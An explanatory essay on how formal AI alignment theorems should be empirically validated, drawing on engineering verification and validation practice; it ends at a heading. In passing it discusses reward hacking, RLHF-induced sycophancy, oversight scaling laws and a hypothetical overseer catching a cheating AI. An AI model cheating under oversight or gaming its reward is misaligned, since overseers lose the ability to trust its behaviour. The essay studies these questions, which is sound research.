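# What should count as empirical validation of a formal alignment theory

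## Formal alignment theories and the simulations that accompany them

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend. Much of the work is experimental, with researchers training a model, looking at what it does and adjusting the training. A smaller part is mathematical. A formal alignment theory is a set of definitions and assumptions about AI systems and the people who oversee them, used to prove theorems about alignment. A theorem might put a ceiling on how often a system causes harm, or show that no training method can succeed under certain conditions. According to *Alignment via Generalization* (2026), alignment is difficult partly because there is no general theory with useful guarantees.

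Many of these papers follow the proof with a shorter section on a toy simulation. The author writes the simulation's environment, agents and noise, usually to match the theorem's assumptions. The program runs hundreds or thousands of times, the results satisfy the bound, and the paper reports that the experiments "confirm" or "validate" the theory. How persuasive this is depends on which of the paper's claims the simulation bears on.

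### The theorem, the bridging claim and the practical conclusion

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) is a good case to examine, partly because the work is careful. It studies a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI proposes and blocks the ones too likely to cause harm. Nobody knows the true probability of harm, because nobody has the true description of the world. So the guardrail keeps a list of candidate descriptions, called theories, and updates the probability of each as data come in. It then sets aside the implausible theories, finds the remaining one that gives the proposed action the highest probability of harm, and uses that figure as an upper bound on the true probability.

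Let $P(i^*)$ be the guardrail's prior probability for the true theory, and let $\delta$ be the acceptable chance of failure. The guardrail ranks the theories by their current probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. If $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the bound holds at every time step and for every action.

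A reader can come away from this with three different claims:

- **The theorem.** If the true theory is on the list with nonzero starting probability, and $\alpha$ is small enough, the bound holds. A proof settles this.
- **The bridging claim.** Some real system satisfies the theorem's assumptions, with stated parameter values. Here, the list inside an actual guardrail would have to include a correct account of the world and of what counts as harm, someone would have to know roughly what starting probability that account has, and a computer would have to be able to do the updating.
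- **The practical conclusion.** An AI behind this guardrail will therefore cause harm no more often than the threshold allows.

The practical conclusion requires both a valid proof and true assumptions. True assumptions don't establish it if the proof has a gap. If the proof is valid but the list lacks the true theory, the theorem is still true but implies nothing about that AI, which might be safe for other reasons.

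The simulation in the same paper is a fair check on the algebra and the code, but it can't test the bridging claim, which holds in the program by construction. Its world is a ten-armed slot machine whose payoffs depend on a hidden string of ten binary digits, and which explodes if a payoff is too high. The candidate theories are the 1,024 possible strings, all equally probable at the start, so the experimenters have guaranteed that the true theory is on the list with starting probability 1/1,024. They can therefore calculate that $\alpha$ has to be below about 0.00005 for a 5% chance of failure. Nobody has the corresponding number for a guardrail on a deployed AI. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and counted how often the bound exceeded the true probability of harm. They don't present this as a test of the bridging claim, and they close with six open problems, including how to compute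 the probabilities at scale and how to correct for mistakes by the neural network that would estimate the bound.

Other writers draw practical conclusions directly from theorems. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) concludes from a set of impossibility theorems that current AI development is "engineering malpractice". One of the theorems states that checking a policy's safety is coNP-complete (roughly, that no known method does it quickly in the worst case). The paper's section "The Empirical & Practical Validation" contains an argument about the reliability society will demand, a comparison with the safety record of airlines, and the observation that self-driving cars still fail. Even if all of this is right, it doesn't show that the systems companies actually train are among the hard cases. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is also pessimistic but more careful on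 this point. It cites a proof that deciding whether a system has a non-trivial alignment property on every input is NP-hard for simple feed-forward networks and undecidable for architectures that can run any program, but it acknowledges that some restricted systems may still be easy to verify.

### Terms the theories share

Many of the theories concern reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers written by people. Then people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, often a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single score. They commonly assume that the probability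 of a person preferring answer A to answer B is an S-shaped function of only the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher.

Training increases a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for the true reward, which is what the developers want and nobody observes directly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward hacking as occurring when optimisation moves a model towards outputs with a high proxy reward but a worse true reward. *Alignment via Generalization* equates the alignment problem with the gap between the true objective and the proxy.

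To stop the assistant from drifting into regions where the reward model is wrong, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They measure the move with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

which is the average, over outcomes drawn from $P$, of how much more probable $P$ makes them than $Q$ does, on a log scale. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Against a fair coin, a coin that lands heads 60% of the time has a divergence of about 0.02, and one that lands heads 90% of the time about 0.37. Theorists have another use for the same quantity. It measures how fast data can tell two hypotheses apart, which is how it gets into proofs about what a learner can't find out from limited feedback.

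A lower bound on a quantity is a value that it can't go below. A simulation's random seed is the number that starts its random-number generator. The same seed reproduces the same run, so authors use several seeds and report the average and spread of the results. A p-value is the probability of getting results at least as extreme as the observed ones if a stated null hypothesis, typically that there is no difference, were true.

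### What the theories assert

Formal alignment theories come in roughly four kinds, and it matters which kind is on the table, because different observations would count against each.

Guarantees are upper bounds on harm or error. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that an agent built to accept correction and shutdown fails in a single step with probability at most a constant times $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\mathrm{model}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{ctrl}}$ is the agent's planning error and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{model}}$ is the error in what it has learned to value. The bridging claim would need a number for each error. The number for the learning error is hard to supply because it is the largest error over every possible history, and a low average on a test set doesn't bound that maximum.

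*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes a growing body of worst-case impossibility results, which are lower bounds on error or effort. For example, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives the result that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy reward brings about catastrophe unless an astronomical number of bits go into specifying the proxy. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, gives a lower bound on the loss from biased feedback, and Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, gives one on how much people and AIs must communicate before they agree. A result about the worst member of a class doesn't predict failure on an ordinary member, and success on an ordinary member doesn't refute it.

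*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) treats human feedback as a communication channel of limited capacity. Suppose a person might want any of 1,024 things, all equally likely, and the feedback carries three bits about which one. By a standard inequality from information theory, a learner then picks the wrong thing at least 60% of the time. Cao pairs this kind of lower bound with an upper bound on the learner's error, but the two bound the same quantity only under what Cao calls "matched conditions": the training data must come from the same artificial mixture of targets used in the lower-bound proof, and the loss must take a particular form. The claim that a real feedback process meets these conditions is again a bridging claim.

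Scaling forms predict a curve instead of a bound. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models oversight as a game between two players and derives the overseer's chance of winning from the gap in their Elo ratings. At a gap of 400 points, the predicted chance is 51.7% in a debate game and 9.4% in a wargame. Measurements can contradict a curve by falling above or below it, so a scaling form is easier to falsify than a bound.

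The last kind is a claimed mechanism, an account of why some behaviour appears. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) ask why assistants agree with users' false beliefs more often after RLHF. In their idealised model, training increases such agreement exactly when agreement and exponentiated reward are positively correlated among the starting model's answers. A researcher can measure that correlation before training. Validating the mechanism takes more than observing the predicted trend, since the trend could have another cause.

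### Simulation as ordinary practice

Accompanying simulations are normal in machine-learning theory, and alignment theorists did not invent them. *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024), a paper on learning in general, documents the practice unusually well. It starts from the classical bounds on how badly a trained model can do on new data. Those bounds assume that the new data come from the same probability distribution as the training data, which in deployment they often don't. The paper replaces the single distribution with a credal set, a closed and convex set of distributions, and assumes that the new data come from a distribution in that set.

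NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has authors fill in a checklist about their methods. Under reproducibility, Caprio and colleagues list three synthetic experiments: one is "a sanity check", another shows that a new bound is tighter than the classical one, and the last "validates empirically Theorem 4.5". They say the usual measures of statistical significance are "not necessary" because they sample from known distributions. They list as a limitation the assumption that the true distribution lies in the credal set. But they chose the distributions themselves, so they could make that assumption true. In the experiment on tightness, for instance, the credal set consists of all mixtures of three bell curves, centred at −5, 0 and 5, and the test data come from the middle one, which belongs to the set.

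In the experiment that "validates" Theorem 4.5, Caprio and colleagues generated labelled data and flipped some labels at random so that no classifier could be perfect. They then picked whichever of 100 simple classifiers did best on the training data and compared its excess error on test data with the theorem's bound. The excess error was below the bound every time. With 100 samples, for example, it was 0.040 against a bound of 0.076.

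The bound in that comparison looks wrong. The formula in Theorem 4.5 shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so ten times the data should cut the bound by a factor of about three. The printed values fall by a factor of ten, from 0.760 at 10 samples to 0.076 at 100, and they match the classical formula for the easier case in which a perfect classifier exists. At 500 samples the table lists 0.015, but the theorem's formula gives at least about 0.12 at the stated 5% failure probability. This doesn't undermine the theorem, because the correct bound is looser and the simulated errors still fall below it. But the experiment seems to have passed without using Theorem 4.5's bound, which suggests that it has little power to detect a mistake.

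Caprio and colleagues cite three earlier theory papers as precedents for experiments of this sort, and the practice has spread to AI governance. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), simulated agents of varying intelligence work through several scenarios, with 100 runs of each. Raising the intelligence parameter from 0.9 to its maximum of 1.0 makes the agents only 1.02 to 1.12 times faster. A figure caption describes this as "confirming" that 0.9 nearly reaches the theoretical ceiling, but that ceiling is the same program run with the parameter at 1.0.

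These programs are worth running because they catch dropped constants and sign errors, at least when the author puts the right formula in. For some theories, there is also little else to run. Nayebi motivates the work on human–AI agreement by pointing out that AI systems as generally capable as the theory supposes do not exist yet. Engineers use *verification* for checking that a computation correctly carries out a stated model, and *validation* for comparing the model with measurements of the real system. Most of the simulations above are verification, although the papers often describe them as validation.

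### Why the wording matters

What counts as empirical validation of a formal alignment theory matters to someone deciding whether a company's AI agent may move customers' money. Suppose they have a paper with an "empirically validated" guarantee that the agent's guardrail keeps the chance of harm per action below 1%. The abstract could read the same whether the validation was a slot-machine simulation or a measurement of the guardrail's assumptions in the agent itself, under conditions like the ones it will meet. The simulation would give them some reason to trust the proof, but no information about whether its assumptions hold for their agent. The measurement would also give them some evidence about whether the 1% bound applies to that agent.

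Impossibility results lead to the opposite mistake. A funder who reads that simulations have "confirmed" a lower bound may drop research that would have worked on the systems people build. The bound concerned a worst case that the simulation's author had to construct by hand.

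## Verification and validation as engineers define them

Engineers use computer models to assess reactors, aircraft and buildings, sometimes in accidents that nobody could stage as a test, so they have had to be precise about what a successful simulation shows. *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003) gives two definitions that US standards still largely follow. Verification is the process of determining that a program accurately represents its developer's description of the model and solves the model accurately. Validation is the process of determining how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use.

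The US Department of Defense (DoD) published both definitions in 1994. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) added the words about solving the model in its 1998 guide to validating fluid-dynamics simulations. The DoD's wording didn't clearly cover cases where a programmer enters the right equations but gets a wrong answer because the computer solves them too coarsely. Oberkampf and colleagues also quote a shorter version from the engineer Patrick Roache: "Verification deals with mathematics; validation deals with physics."

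Oberkampf and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a triangular diagram that the Society for Computer Simulation drew in 1979. Its corners are reality, the conceptual model (the equations and data that describe the system) and the computerized model (the program). Verification checks the program against the conceptual model, and validation checks the program against reality. The society called the check between the conceptual model and reality *qualification*, which determines whether the conceptual model is adequate for its intended domain. Oberkampf and colleagues leave qualification out of their report, but it is the most important of the three checks for alignment theory, because it covers the bridging claim that a real system satisfies a theorem's assumptions.

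The wording has changed little since. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), developed partly in response to the investigation of the Columbia shuttle accident, defines validation almost identically. It also restores the neglected side of the triangle under the name "conceptual validation". DoD (2024) still omits the solution from its definition of verification. Mechanical engineers have a common vocabulary in a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Terminology in Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2022). In ASME's teaching slides, *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), which cite that standard, verification compares a numerical solution with the exact solution of the mathematical model, and validation compares a simulation with experimental measurements.

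Machine learning uses the word "validation" differently. Developers hold back a validation set during training and use it to choose between versions of a model, then measure the final version on a separate test set. *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (2025) points out that the test set, rather than the validation set, does what engineers call validation. Systems engineers use the terms in yet another way, with verification meaning checking a product against its specification and validation meaning checking that it meets its users' needs. To reduce the confusion, several engineering societies are building what *A Cross-Society Collaboration Project, Mapping Consistency Confirmation Frameworks of Different Communities* calls a "Rosetta Stone" for the terms.

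### Verification

ASME divides verification into two activities. Code verification determines whether the program correctly implements the mathematical model. Solution verification estimates how accurate a particular output is when the exact answer is unknown.

Code verification needs a problem with a known answer, but engineers rarely know the exact answers to the equations they care about. The method of manufactured solutions chooses an answer first and then builds a problem that it solves.

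Take a metal rod of length 1 whose temperature $u$ has stopped changing. With no heating along the rod, the temperature obeys $u''(x) = 0$. The tester picks an arbitrary function, say $\hat u(x) = \sin(\pi x)$, which is zero at both ends. It doesn't solve the equation, because its second derivative is $-\pi^2 \sin(\pi x)$ instead of zero. So the tester puts that leftover on the right-hand side:

$$u''(x) = -\pi^2 \sin(\pi x), \qquad u(0) = u(1) = 0.$$

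The chosen function solves the new equation exactly, and the tester can now run the program on it and measure the error.

Suppose the program divides the rod into equal intervals of width $h$ and approximates the second derivative at each point by $(u_{i-1} - 2u_i + u_{i+1})/h^2$. The error should shrink in proportion to $h^2$, so doubling the number of intervals should cut it to a quarter. The table gives the error at the middle of the rod, where the true value is 1, for a correct program and for one where a typo multiplies the second derivative by 1.01.

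| Intervals | Error, correct program | Error, faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0530 | 0.0426 |
| 8 | 0.0130 | 0.0029 |
| 16 | 0.0032 | −0.0067 |
| 32 | 0.0008 | −0.0091 |

The correct program's error falls by a factor of about four each time, while the faulty program's error levels off near −0.01. But with eight intervals the faulty program is more accurate, because the errors from the typing mistake and the coarse grid happen to cancel, so a tester who made only that comparison would have preferred the wrong program.

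This is why Roy, in *Verification*, calls the rate at which the error shrinks the most rigorous criterion for code verification. If $e_h$ is the error at spacing $h$ and $e_{2h}$ the error at twice that spacing, the observed order of accuracy is

$$\hat p = \frac{\ln(e_{2h}/e_h)}{\ln 2},$$

which is 2.03 for the correct program between four and eight intervals, against a theoretical value of 2. Roy carries out the same test for heat flow in a flat plate, with a manufactured temperature made of a constant 400 kelvin plus a few sines and cosines. He refines the grid from 9 × 9 points to 129 × 129, and the observed order approaches two. The manufactured temperature doesn't have to be physically realistic, and usually isn't.

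Oberkampf and colleagues describe an experiment in which Knupp and Salari tried the method on 21 coding mistakes. It exposed every mistake that stopped the program from solving its equations correctly, and missed only those that left the answers correct, such as code that ran slower than necessary. A check on rates would also have flagged the bound that looks wrong in the learning-theory experiment by Caprio and colleagues.

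In solution verification, engineers don't know the exact answer, so they estimate the error from how the output changes as they refine the grid. One technique, Richardson extrapolation, relies on the error shrinking at the theoretical rate. In the rod example, the correct program gives a midpoint temperature of 1.01295 with eight intervals and 1.00322 with sixteen. If the error falls to a quarter each time the number of intervals doubles, the error remaining at sixteen intervals is a third of the difference between these values, or 0.00324. The actual error is 0.00322. ASME also counts statistical sampling error among the errors to estimate at this stage. Increasing the number of runs of a toy simulation from 100 to 10,000 is therefore solution verification, because it makes the program's average output more precise and changes nothing else about the evidence.

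Engineers have reason to take verification and validation seriously. Oberkampf and colleagues cite Les Hatton's seven-year study of more than 100 scientific programs in regular use. Hatton concluded that people should treat the output of many such programs with as much disbelief as they would an unconfirmed physical experiment.

### Proof assistants

Engineers disagree about whether verification is ever finished. Oberkampf and colleagues think anyone is unlikely to prove a complex physics code correct, so they compare verification to building a legal case, in which evidence that the code works keeps accumulating. Roache compares it to proving a theorem. On his view, verification of a fixed piece of code can end, although someone may later find a mistake in the verification, as sometimes happens with proofs.

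Verification can come much closer to completion for an actual theorem. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the definitions, assumptions, theorem and proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before. Once a proof passes, a hidden gap in the reasoning is very unlikely. A reader still has to check that the formal statement matches the one in the paper, but that is much less work than checking the whole proof.

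Lean certifies that the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions, but it cannot check whether they describe anything real. Someone could define an "aligned" agent as one that takes at most ten actions and prove that every agent with a nine-action limit is aligned, and Lean would accept the proof. The assumptions might also contradict each other. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so Lean would then accept a proof that the agent is safe and another that it is dangerous. An author can rule out a contradiction by constructing one example that satisfies all the assumptions, but that example might be nothing like any existing AI system.

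A machine-checked proof therefore completes one side of the 1979 triangle for the theorem, though not for the accompanying simulation. It does nothing to complete the two sides that connect to reality.

### Validation

Validation requires measurements. According to Oberkampf and colleagues, engineers estimate the numerical error in the computation and the uncertainty in the experiment, then compare the computed results with the measured ones. They have to assume that measurements are the best available reflection of reality, but not that the measurements are more accurate than the computation.

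Roy and Oberkampf (2012), in *Validation*, recommend that modellers and experimenters design a validation experiment together and that the experimenters measure every input the simulation needs, such as initial conditions and loads. The experimenters should then give the modellers those inputs but withhold the measured outcome until the modellers have committed to a prediction.

Engineers often can't run such an experiment on the complete system, so they break it into progressively simpler tiers: subsystems, benchmark cases that combine a few physical effects, and unit problems that isolate one. For a car crash, a subsystem might be the front of the car, and a unit problem might be crushing a single steel tube. Success at one tier supports the model at the tiers above and below, but how strongly depends on the physics. Oberkampf and colleagues consider the inference strong for smooth fluid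 flow and rigid bodies, and commonly weak for turbulent flames and fractures. In the weak cases, the way the parts interact is poorly understood, and engineers can't learn much about it by testing the parts alone.

Calibration also compares a model with data, and people often mistake it for validation. It means adjusting the model's parameters until the model fits the data. Engineers who study vibration, for example, often don't know how stiff a structure's joints are, so they shake the structure and tune the stiffness in the model until the computed vibrations match. Oberkampf and colleagues note, with some disapproval, that most of these engineers call this validation. The tuning is useful, but the resulting agreement can't count as a test, because the modeller arranged it. Roy and Oberkampf say that calibration produces a modified model, and that engineers still have to assess its accuracy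 against new data. The DoD's current definition blurs the distinction by adding that validation includes applying data to refine a model's accuracy.

The AIAA restricts the term "prediction" to the use of a model under conditions for which nobody has validated it. A validation result is a record of how accurate the model was in particular cases, and any claim about a new case is an inference from that record.

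How far the inference has to stretch depends on two regions. The validation domain is the range of conditions in which someone has compared the model with measurements and found satisfactory agreement. The application domain is the range in which people will rely on its conclusions. Oberkampf and colleagues draw three possible relationships between them:

- **The validation domain covers the application domain.** They say this is the usual situation in engineering design.
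- **The domains partly overlap.** Their examples include crash models for new car structures and the entry of space probes into another planet's atmosphere.
- **The domains don't overlap at all.** They believe this is the position for many high-consequence systems, because nobody can run experiments under closely related conditions. Reactors in failure conditions and nuclear-waste repositories are among their examples.

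Roy and Oberkampf give a numerical example of how the allowance for error grows when a model is used outside its validation domain. In hypothetical experiments at five pressures from 1 to 3 megapascals, a model's predictions of nozzle thrust are off by 23.0 to 28.8 newtons. The model is to be used at 6 megapascals. A straight line fitted to the five errors reaches 35.6 newtons at that pressure, and the statistical uncertainty of extending the line adds 9.7. The engineer should therefore allow for an error of 45.3 newtons, over 50% more than the largest one measured. Even this is optimistic if the error doesn't keep growing in a straight line.

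That last assumption is why experiments that find where a model fails are valuable. Suppose the engineer tested the nozzle at 4 megapascals and the error jumped to 200 newtons. The engineer would then know not to use the line at 6 megapascals, which another dozen successes around 2 megapascals could not have shown. The result would also mark an edge of the validation domain, and it might reveal a physical effect missing from the model. Oberkampf and colleagues describe how reactor safety planners rank physical phenomena by importance before deciding what to test. Sometimes an experiment reveals an important phenomenon that was not on their list, and the planners have to revise the whole programme.

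### Measuring the disagreement

Engineers can't determine the size of a model's error from the raw difference between simulation and experiment alone, because both numbers are uncertain. ASME's V&V 20 standard, now called VVUQ 20, addresses this problem at a single validation point. According to ASME (2026), the standard draws on experimental uncertainty analysis to account for errors in both the solution and the data.

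Let $S$ be the simulated value and $D$ the measured one. The comparison error is

$$E = S - D.$$

$S$ can be wrong because the model is wrong, because the computer solved it inexactly or because the inputs were off. $D$ can be wrong because of measurement error. So $E$ equals the model's own error plus a mixture of the other three. If those three are independent, the uncertainty they contribute is the root sum of squares

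$$u_{\text{val}} = \sqrt{u_{\text{num}}^2 + u_{\text{input}}^2 + u_D^2},$$

where the terms are the numerical, input and data uncertainties. The model's own error then probably lies in the range $E \pm u_{\text{val}}$.

Imagine a model of oversight which predicts that a human overseer will catch a cheating AI in 62% of trials. In an experiment the overseer catches it in 55%. Let the numerical uncertainty be 0.01, the input uncertainty 0.03 and the data uncertainty 0.04, which is roughly what 155 trials would give. Then

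$$E = 0.62 - 0.55 = 0.07, \qquad u_{\text{val}} = \sqrt{0.01^2 + 0.03^2 + 0.04^2} \approx 0.051.$$

The range for the model's error is about 0.02 to 0.12, so the model probably overestimates the overseer. The evidence isn't overwhelming, since a range twice as wide would include zero.

The formula also shows where more work would help. Extra simulation runs are usually much cheaper than extra human trials, but here even unlimited runs, which would remove the numerical uncertainty completely, would lower $u_{\text{val}}$ only from 0.051 to 0.050. Running about 2,500 trials with people instead of 155 would cut the data uncertainty to 0.01 and $u_{\text{val}}$ to 0.033.

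An $E$ smaller than $u_{\text{val}}$ does not mean the model has passed. With a data uncertainty of 0.20, $u_{\text{val}}$ would also be about 0.20, and the same 7-point discrepancy would fall within it. The model would be no better than before, but the experiment would be too imprecise to detect the problem.

Input uncertainty can be significant even for simple objects. Eça, Dowding and colleagues (2022) apply this procedure and a related ASME one to a hollow, tapered beam, clamped at one end and loaded along half its length. To estimate the modelling error in how far the tip bends, they have to allow for variation in the material's stiffness and some flexibility in the clamp.

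### Whether validation includes adequacy

Engineers disagree about whether validating a model includes judging that its error, say seven points, is acceptable. Oberkampf and colleagues define validation as comparing the model's predictions with data, and they exclude any judgement about whether the agreement is good enough. They acknowledge that the DoD community reads its own definition more broadly, to include finding the model adequate for its application.

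*Grounds for trust* (2019), a philosophical paper on why people are entitled to believe computer simulations, quotes an account that supports the broader reading. The account has three steps: measure the model's accuracy against experiments, interpolate or extrapolate to the conditions of intended use, and determine whether the estimated accuracy there meets the requirements. Oberkampf and colleagues would call only the first step validation.

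Institutions tend to separate validation from judging whether a model suits its intended use, though their terms differ. DoD has a distinct stage called accreditation, the official certification that a model is acceptable for a specific purpose. ASME lists adequacy separately from validation and counts cost and ease of use as part of adequacy. Under ASME's standard for medical devices, the credibility a model needs depends on how heavily a decision relies on the model and on the consequences of a wrong decision.

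Both sides agree that a model's intended use matters. It determines which experiments are worth running and how accurate the model has to be. *Reproducible Validation and Replication Studies in Nanoscale Physics* (2020) lists key principles of ASME's first standard, including that validation is specific to a particular model and intended use. On either reading, a claim that a model is "validated" is incomplete unless it states the intended use.

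The narrow reading, which separates measuring a theory's error from deciding whether that error is tolerable, suits alignment theory better. Two people can agree that a theory overestimates an overseer by seven points but disagree about whether that is tolerable, because one is choosing a research topic and the other is approving a product. Both can use the measurement if it is kept separate from that decision. The narrow reading also removes the temptation to treat "validated" as a mark of quality, because a validation study can find that the model is very inaccurate.

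### Applying the terms to alignment theories

Most of the vocabulary carries over to a formal alignment theory:

| Engineering term | Counterpart in an alignment theory |
|---|---|
| Conceptual model | The definitions and assumptions |
| Computerized model | The toy simulation |
| Code verification | Checking the proof, and testing the simulation's code on cases with known answers |
| Solution verification | Running enough episodes to make the sampling error small |
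| Qualification, or conceptual validation | Assessing the bridging claim |
| Validation | Comparing a quantity the theory predicts with measurements of a trained model |
| Calibration | Fitting the theory's constants to data |
| Validation domain | The models, tasks and forms of oversight for which someone has made the comparison |
| Application domain | The models, tasks and forms of oversight for which someone will rely on the theorem |

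The ten-armed slot machine test that Bengio and colleagues used to check their guardrail resembles the method of manufactured solutions. They chose the true theory in advance and built a world in which it was true, much as the tester of the rod program chose a sine wave and built an equation to fit it. Both are respectable ways to look for mistakes, but no engineer would treat the sine wave as evidence about the temperature of a real rod.

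The same tiers apply to a guardrail. A unit problem might test whether its probability estimates are accurate for one simple kind of harm. A subsystem test might put the guardrail around a trained agent in a sandbox, and the complete system would be the agent working with real customers. As with flames and fractures, success on the parts would support claims about the whole system only to the extent that people understand how the parts interact.

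The mapping is inexact in other ways too. A theorem, unlike a differential-equation solver, has no grid to refine and no order of accuracy, and a valid proof introduces no numerical error. In much of computational physics, the core equations, such as those for the conservation of mass and energy, are well established, and a large part of the difficulty lies in solving them. An alignment theory derives its conclusions exactly, but from assumptions that may be only months old. Most of the risk is therefore in the step from reality to the conceptual model, which Oberkampf and colleagues could reasonably leave out.

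The comparison $E = S - D$ is a poor fit for many theorems because it needs a single predicted value, and a worst-case bound doesn't supply one. Suppose a theorem guarantees a harm rate of at most 0.30 and the measured rate is 0.02. The difference of 0.28 could be slack in the bound, or the system could be safe for reasons unrelated to the theorem, so the difference can't be read as the theory's error. Only a measured rate above the bound is informative in the way that $E$ is. If the measured rate were 0.40 with an uncertainty of 0.03, the system would almost certainly violate at least one of the theorem's assumptions, provided the proof is valid and the experimenters measured the quantity the theorem bounds. Theories that predict a curve, like Engels's model of an overseer's chance of winning, fit the engineering comparison much better because they give a value of $S$ for each condition.

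The domain of validation is also harder to define for AI systems. The nozzle's conditions differ in pressure, so an engineer can see that 6 megapascals is twice the highest pressure tested. Oberkampf and colleagues admit that even in physics, judging how near a new case is to the tested ones can be "a topological question applied to an ill-defined space". The space is even less well defined for AI agents, which can differ in size, training data, tools and task length, with no accepted way to combine these differences into a distance. If a guardrail's estimates proved accurate for an agent that answers customers' emails, nobody could yet calculate how much error to allow for when the agent starts moving customers' money.

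## What a simulation built from a theorem's assumptions can show

When a toy simulation agrees with the theorem it accompanies, the agreement can feel like a discovery. The author ran a program and got numbers that nobody had seen before. But there was never much doubt that the numbers would agree with the theorem, for two reasons:

1. The theorem holds for every system that satisfies its assumptions.
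2. The simulated system satisfies them, because the author wrote it to.

Together these imply that the theorem holds for the simulated system, and anyone can work that out without running the program. If the results break the bound anyway, one of the two statements is false: either the proof has a gap, or the code does something its author didn't intend. (Many bounds hold only with high probability, so a few violations can also be bad luck. More runs will settle that.)

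A simulation built from a theorem's assumptions can expose a mistake in the proof or the code, but not a false claim about how the theorem applies to real systems, because the program contains no information about those systems.

### The argument in probabilities

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Let $M$ be the claim that trained models satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and let $S$ be the observation that the simulation agreed with the theorem. Then

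$$\frac{P(S \mid M)}{P(S \mid \text{not } M)} = 1,$$

because the program would print the same numbers whatever trained models are like. Someone who gave $M$ a 20% chance before the simulation should give it 20% afterwards. Ten million runs wouldn't change that, and neither would a p-value calculated from them.

The same simulation does provide evidence about whether the proof is valid. Suppose a reader is 90% confident that it is. A valid proof would certainly pass the simulation, but suppose 70% of the mistakes a proof might contain would also leave the bound satisfied. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.7, or about 1.4, which raises the reader's confidence to 93%. A stricter check that only 10% of mistakes would pass would raise it to 99%. Caprio and colleagues used a weak check in their learning-theory experiment, one that very few mistakes would have failed. They seem to have computed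 the wrong bound, and the errors still fell below it.

Greater confidence in the proof also makes the practical conclusion slightly more credible. If the proof has a 90% chance of being valid and its assumptions independently have a 20% chance of being true, the probability of both is 18%. The sharper check raises it to 19.8%. Even a machine-checked proof could raise it only to 20%, and any further increase has to come from evidence about the assumptions.

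### Two worlds with biased feedback

A theorem about RLHF illustrates what this kind of checking can and can't catch. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) studies human feedback that is systematically wrong on certain inputs. A fraction $\alpha$ of inputs are hard, meaning the feedback on them is biased, and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of that bias. In two possible worlds, the true reward functions agree on every easy input and differ by $\gamma$ on the hard ones. A learner sees $n$ labelled inputs and has to work out which world it is in.

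The proof measures how different the data look in the two worlds. On an easy input they look the same. On a hard input, the proof treats the label as a coin that lands heads with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ in one world and $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ in the other. The KL divergence between these coins is

$$\kappa(\varepsilon) = 2\varepsilon \ln\frac{\tfrac12+\varepsilon}{\tfrac12-\varepsilon} = 4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{artanh}(2\varepsilon).$$

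Only a fraction $\alpha$ of inputs are hard, so $n$ labels give a total divergence of $n\alpha\kappa(\varepsilon)$. A standard inequality then implies that in at least one of the worlds, every learner's expected loss is at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\exp\bigl(-n\alpha\,\kappa(\varepsilon)\bigr).$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one input in twenty is hard and the coins land heads 60% and 40% of the time. The table compares the bound with the expected loss of a simple learner that follows the majority label on hard inputs. The comparison assumes that choosing the wrong world gives a loss of $\gamma$.

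| Labels | Expected labels on hard inputs | Lower bound | Loss from majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.17γ | 0.33γ |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.004γ | 0.08γ |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0.00008γ | 0.02γ |
| 10,000 | 500 | below 10⁻¹⁸γ | below 0.00001γ |

Gaikwad's abstract instead states that any algorithm "needs exponentially many samples" to tell the worlds apart. But the theorem's bound shrinks exponentially as samples accumulate. About 1,360 labels bring it down to $0.001\gamma$, and another 570 bring it down to a tenth of that. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out learning from a couple of thousand labels, and majority voting succeeds with that many.

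The abstract also proposes getting around the supposed barrier with a "calibration oracle" that identifies the inputs where feedback is unreliable. With an oracle, the learner needs on the order of $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ queries, which is 2,000 here if the constant is one, no fewer than the majority vote needs. The majority vote does require knowing which inputs are hard, but the lower bound also covers learners that know this, so it can't be used to measure how much the knowledge helps.

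### An error that a simulation would catch

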